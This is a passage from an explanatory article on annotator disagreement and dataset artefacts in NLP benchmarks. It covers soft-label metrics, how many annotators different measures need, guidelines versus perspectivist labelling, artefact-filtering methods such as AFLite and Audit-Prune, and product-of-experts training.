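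The soft-label score for irony was the Manhattan distance, which sums the differences between the predicted and recorded share of each label. If a system predicts that 60% of annotators will call a reply ironic and 80% do, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The best system averaged 0.422, and a baseline that gave every reply the same prediction averaged 0.518. The best system therefore missed the recorded share by about 21 percentage points on average, and the baseline by 26. Some of this error was unavoidable because each reply had only about five votes. If 70% of the population would call a reply ironic, a system that predicts exactly 70% will miss the share among five annotators by 17 points on average.

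The organisers used cross-entropy in the first two competitions but dropped it because later research found that it behaved counterintuitively. However, Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence, which cross-entropy does not. If 90% of people would call a reply ironic, a system that predicts 100% will differ from the share among five annotators by 10 percentage points on average, while a system that correctly predicts 90% will differ by 12.

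Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. On the irony data, which came from 506 annotators, the winning system had an error rate of 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always choosing the most common label. No other system did significantly better than this baseline. Systems did much better on the inference data, where the same four people had labelled all 500 items. The lowest error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. However, the leading systems also used the annotators' written reasons for their labels, which can reveal the label and aren't included in ordinary benchmarks.

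Examples of an annotator's earlier labels greatly improved the overall winner's predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well the systems would predict new annotators' labels.

These methods also work least well for people with unusual views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors on annotators who disagreed more with others. Annotators who had supplied fewer labels were not significantly harder to predict. A majority vote hides dissenting views, and these algorithms recover them only partly. Some of the error may be unavoidable, because careless annotators also disagree with others and no algorithm can predict random clicks.

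### How many annotators each measure needs

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) studied how many annotators are enough, using the inference items in ChaosNLI, which have 100 labels each. Kohli trained a small language model on soft labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item and always tested it against all 100 labels.

One measure was KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, so a perfect prediction scores zero. The other was entropy correlation, which shows whether the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. Training on labels from 100 annotators improved on training with gold labels, and the table gives the share of that improvement achieved with fewer annotators.

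| Annotators per training item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few annotators are enough to show roughly how common the majority view is, which largely determines KL divergence. Identifying the most divisive items also requires estimating the shares of the less common labels, which takes more votes. The pattern was similar on a dataset of chatbot conversations rated safe or unsafe, where three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation.

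Kohli also tried a simpler substitute for soft labels, adding the same amount of uncertainty to every gold label. This improved KL divergence, but the entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.64 for real soft labels. Accuracy against the majority label was almost the same after training on soft labels (77.8%) as on gold labels (76.9%), so a leaderboard based on accuracy would not have shown most of the benefit.

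The number of annotators matters even more in the test set. Entropy measures how divided the votes on an item are, and entropy from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with entropy from 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for 20. So even a model that predicted exactly how divided 100 people would be on each item would reach an entropy correlation of about 0.44 on a test set with three votes per item. The correlation would probably be higher on a dataset with more clear-cut items than ChaosNLI's inference items, which were chosen because people had disagreed about them. But the group's three votes per comment are probably too few to test whether a model can identify which comments are contested. Collecting 20 votes for each of the 500 comments would take 10,000 labels instead of 1,500.

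### One standard or many views?

The group could also reduce disagreement by telling annotators more precisely what counts as offensive. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.20. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third had only a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15.

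The guidelines also raised the ceiling. Pairs of annotators agreed on 73.9% of labels in the first group and 93.7% in the second. With two possible labels, the highest possible accuracy against one annotator is therefore 74–85% for the first group and 94–97% for the second. But the guidelines changed the target concept too, so the second set of labels can test whether a model applies a particular set of rules, rather than whether it predicts what people find hateful.

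Supporters of a single standard can point out that many systems need one. A social media company has to apply the same policy to everyone, whatever each moderator feels. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and challenge the view behind the labels. If annotators still disagree, someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work, and the dataset's makers can look into both.

The opposing view, often called perspectivism, is that a single label can misrepresent the people who labelled the item. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite a study in which 13 radiology experts diagnosed 427 images. No expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. In an emotion recognition study, annotators matched the majority less than half the time on average.

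A minority may also know something that the majority doesn't. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on disagreement, cites research in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academics. If the academics alone wrote the guidelines, the benchmark could count a better-informed reading as an error.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Guidelines can't anticipate every comment, annotators need time to learn them, and the people who write them may overlook minority views. Keeping every view requires many annotators and specialised methods, and leaves no single answer to check a model against. It also preserves annotators' mistakes along with their opinions. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

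Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, and advise dataset makers to choose based on the intended use. The group should write detailed guidelines if it wants to test a filter that enforces a forum's rules, or collect many personal judgments if it wants to predict how readers will react. Its present dataset suits neither purpose well, because it has no detailed rules and too few votes per comment to survey opinion.

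### Filtering out artefacts

None of these changes would stop the names of football clubs from predicting the labels. To do that, the group could delete some of the comments in which a club's name appears with the label it predicts.

AFLite, which Le Bras and colleagues described in its general form in 2020, removes items whose labels are unusually easy to predict. A language model first turns each text into a fixed list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then train on different random parts of the data and predict the labels of the rest. AFLite removes the items that the classifiers most often get right, and repeats the process on what remains. It doesn't need a list of suspected artefacts, but it removes easy items regardless of why they are easy. It may therefore remove a blatant insult along with a comment whose label is predictable only because it names a football club.

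Audit-Prune, a method by Namjoo and colleagues, targets specific features. They applied it to TruthfulQA with the six features of wording, such as negation and length, that partly separate its true answers from its false ones:

1. Train a classifier on the six features and measure its AUC on pairs left out of training.
2. Calculate how the true and false answers differ on each feature, on average.
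3. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces those differences.
4. Remove the pair with the highest score, retrain the classifier and recalculate the scores. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen target, here 0.53.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that leave the AUC within the target.

The score in the third step is:

score = Σ |weight of feature| × |difference within the pair|

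The differences are in standard deviations, and the sum includes only features on which the pair follows the overall pattern. Suppose true answers usually have more negations and more words than false ones, and the classifier gives these features weights of 0.8 and 0.1. A pair whose true answer has fewer words but 1.5 standard deviations more negations scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Its length adds nothing because it doesn't follow the pattern.

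Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The AUC of the six-feature classifier fell from 0.715 to 0.528 (95% confidence interval 0.503 to 0.557), so a slight leak probably remains. When AFLite kept the same number of pairs, the AUC was 0.603. This comparison favours Audit-Prune because it chose pairs using the same six features as the classifier.

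In a fairer test, Namjoo and colleagues took the nine classifiers built on language models' internal representations, retrained them on the 476 pairs and tested them again on the reversed pairs, in which the false answers have the negations and hedges. Eight of the nine improved, five of them significantly. One rose from 43% to 63%. Training on 476 randomly chosen pairs did not help these five, and none of the nine changed significantly on the ordinary factual pairs. But two still scored below 50% on the reversed pairs, and the six-feature classifier still got every reversed pair wrong because of the faint pattern left in the data.

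#### What filtering misses and what it removes

Audit-Prune can remove only the artefacts that someone has thought to list, so other cues may remain in the 476 pairs.

Filtering can also change what a benchmark covers. Audit-Prune kept 78 of the 100 TruthfulQA pairs in the general misconceptions category, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 1 of 10 on politics. The algorithm treats "nothing" as part of the leak, even when it is the natural true answer to a question about a superstition. The ranking of 14 models on the 476 remaining pairs correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on the full set, slightly below the 0.96 average for random subsets of the same size.

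Schwartz and Stanovsky argued in 2022 that balancing every feature would remove real signal along with the artefacts. In the running example, 100 of the 140 comments with a swear word are offensive, compared with 50 of the 360 without one. To break this link with the fewest deletions, the group would have to remove about 94 of the 100 offensive comments that contain swear words. Swearing would then no longer predict the label, but the test set would have lost nearly two thirds of its offensive comments. If the group also balanced every other word and every combination of words, nothing in the text would predict the labels, and even a perfect judge of offence could do no better than chance.

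Filtering is therefore safest for features unrelated to the target concept, such as a forum's name. Swear words are partly legitimate evidence, so adding comments in which they are misleading would do less damage than deleting comments in which they correctly predict the label.

### Training models to ignore known cues

Developers can also try to make a model rely less on an artefact that remains in the data. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, first trained a partial-input baseline on SNLI that saw only the second sentence of each pair. The main model then trained on both sentences, with each pair weighted by roughly:

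weight = 1 / c^1.5

Here c is the baseline's confidence in its answer. A pair on which the baseline is 95% confident gets a weight of about 1.1, and one on which it is 40% confident gets about 4. The main model therefore learns more from pairs that are hard to label from one sentence. However, the weight is the same whether the baseline is right or wrong, so the method also gives little weight to pairs in which an artefact makes the baseline confident in the wrong label. These pairs could teach the main model not to rely on the artefact.

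The effects were small. Accuracy on SNLI was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training, and the share of answers that matched the baseline's fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The fall is weak evidence, partly because Mathew gives the baseline's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, and the higher figure is incompatible with the reported matches if all the models answered the same test items. The matches also include answers that both models got right for good reasons. A test on items where relying on the artefacts gives the wrong answer would have been more informative.

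Other attempts have had mixed results. Training on masked images helped somewhat in Dembinsky and colleagues' study, but the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tried made a chatbot overconfident.

Even a successful method would leave the test set unchanged, so classifiers could still score points by relying on the same artefacts. If a developer retrained the swear-word classifier until it judged comments as well as the concept classifier does, it would still score 82% on the 500 comments. If it ended up slightly worse than the concept classifier at judging offence, it would drop down the leaderboard, even though it would do far better than the original on the gaming forum.
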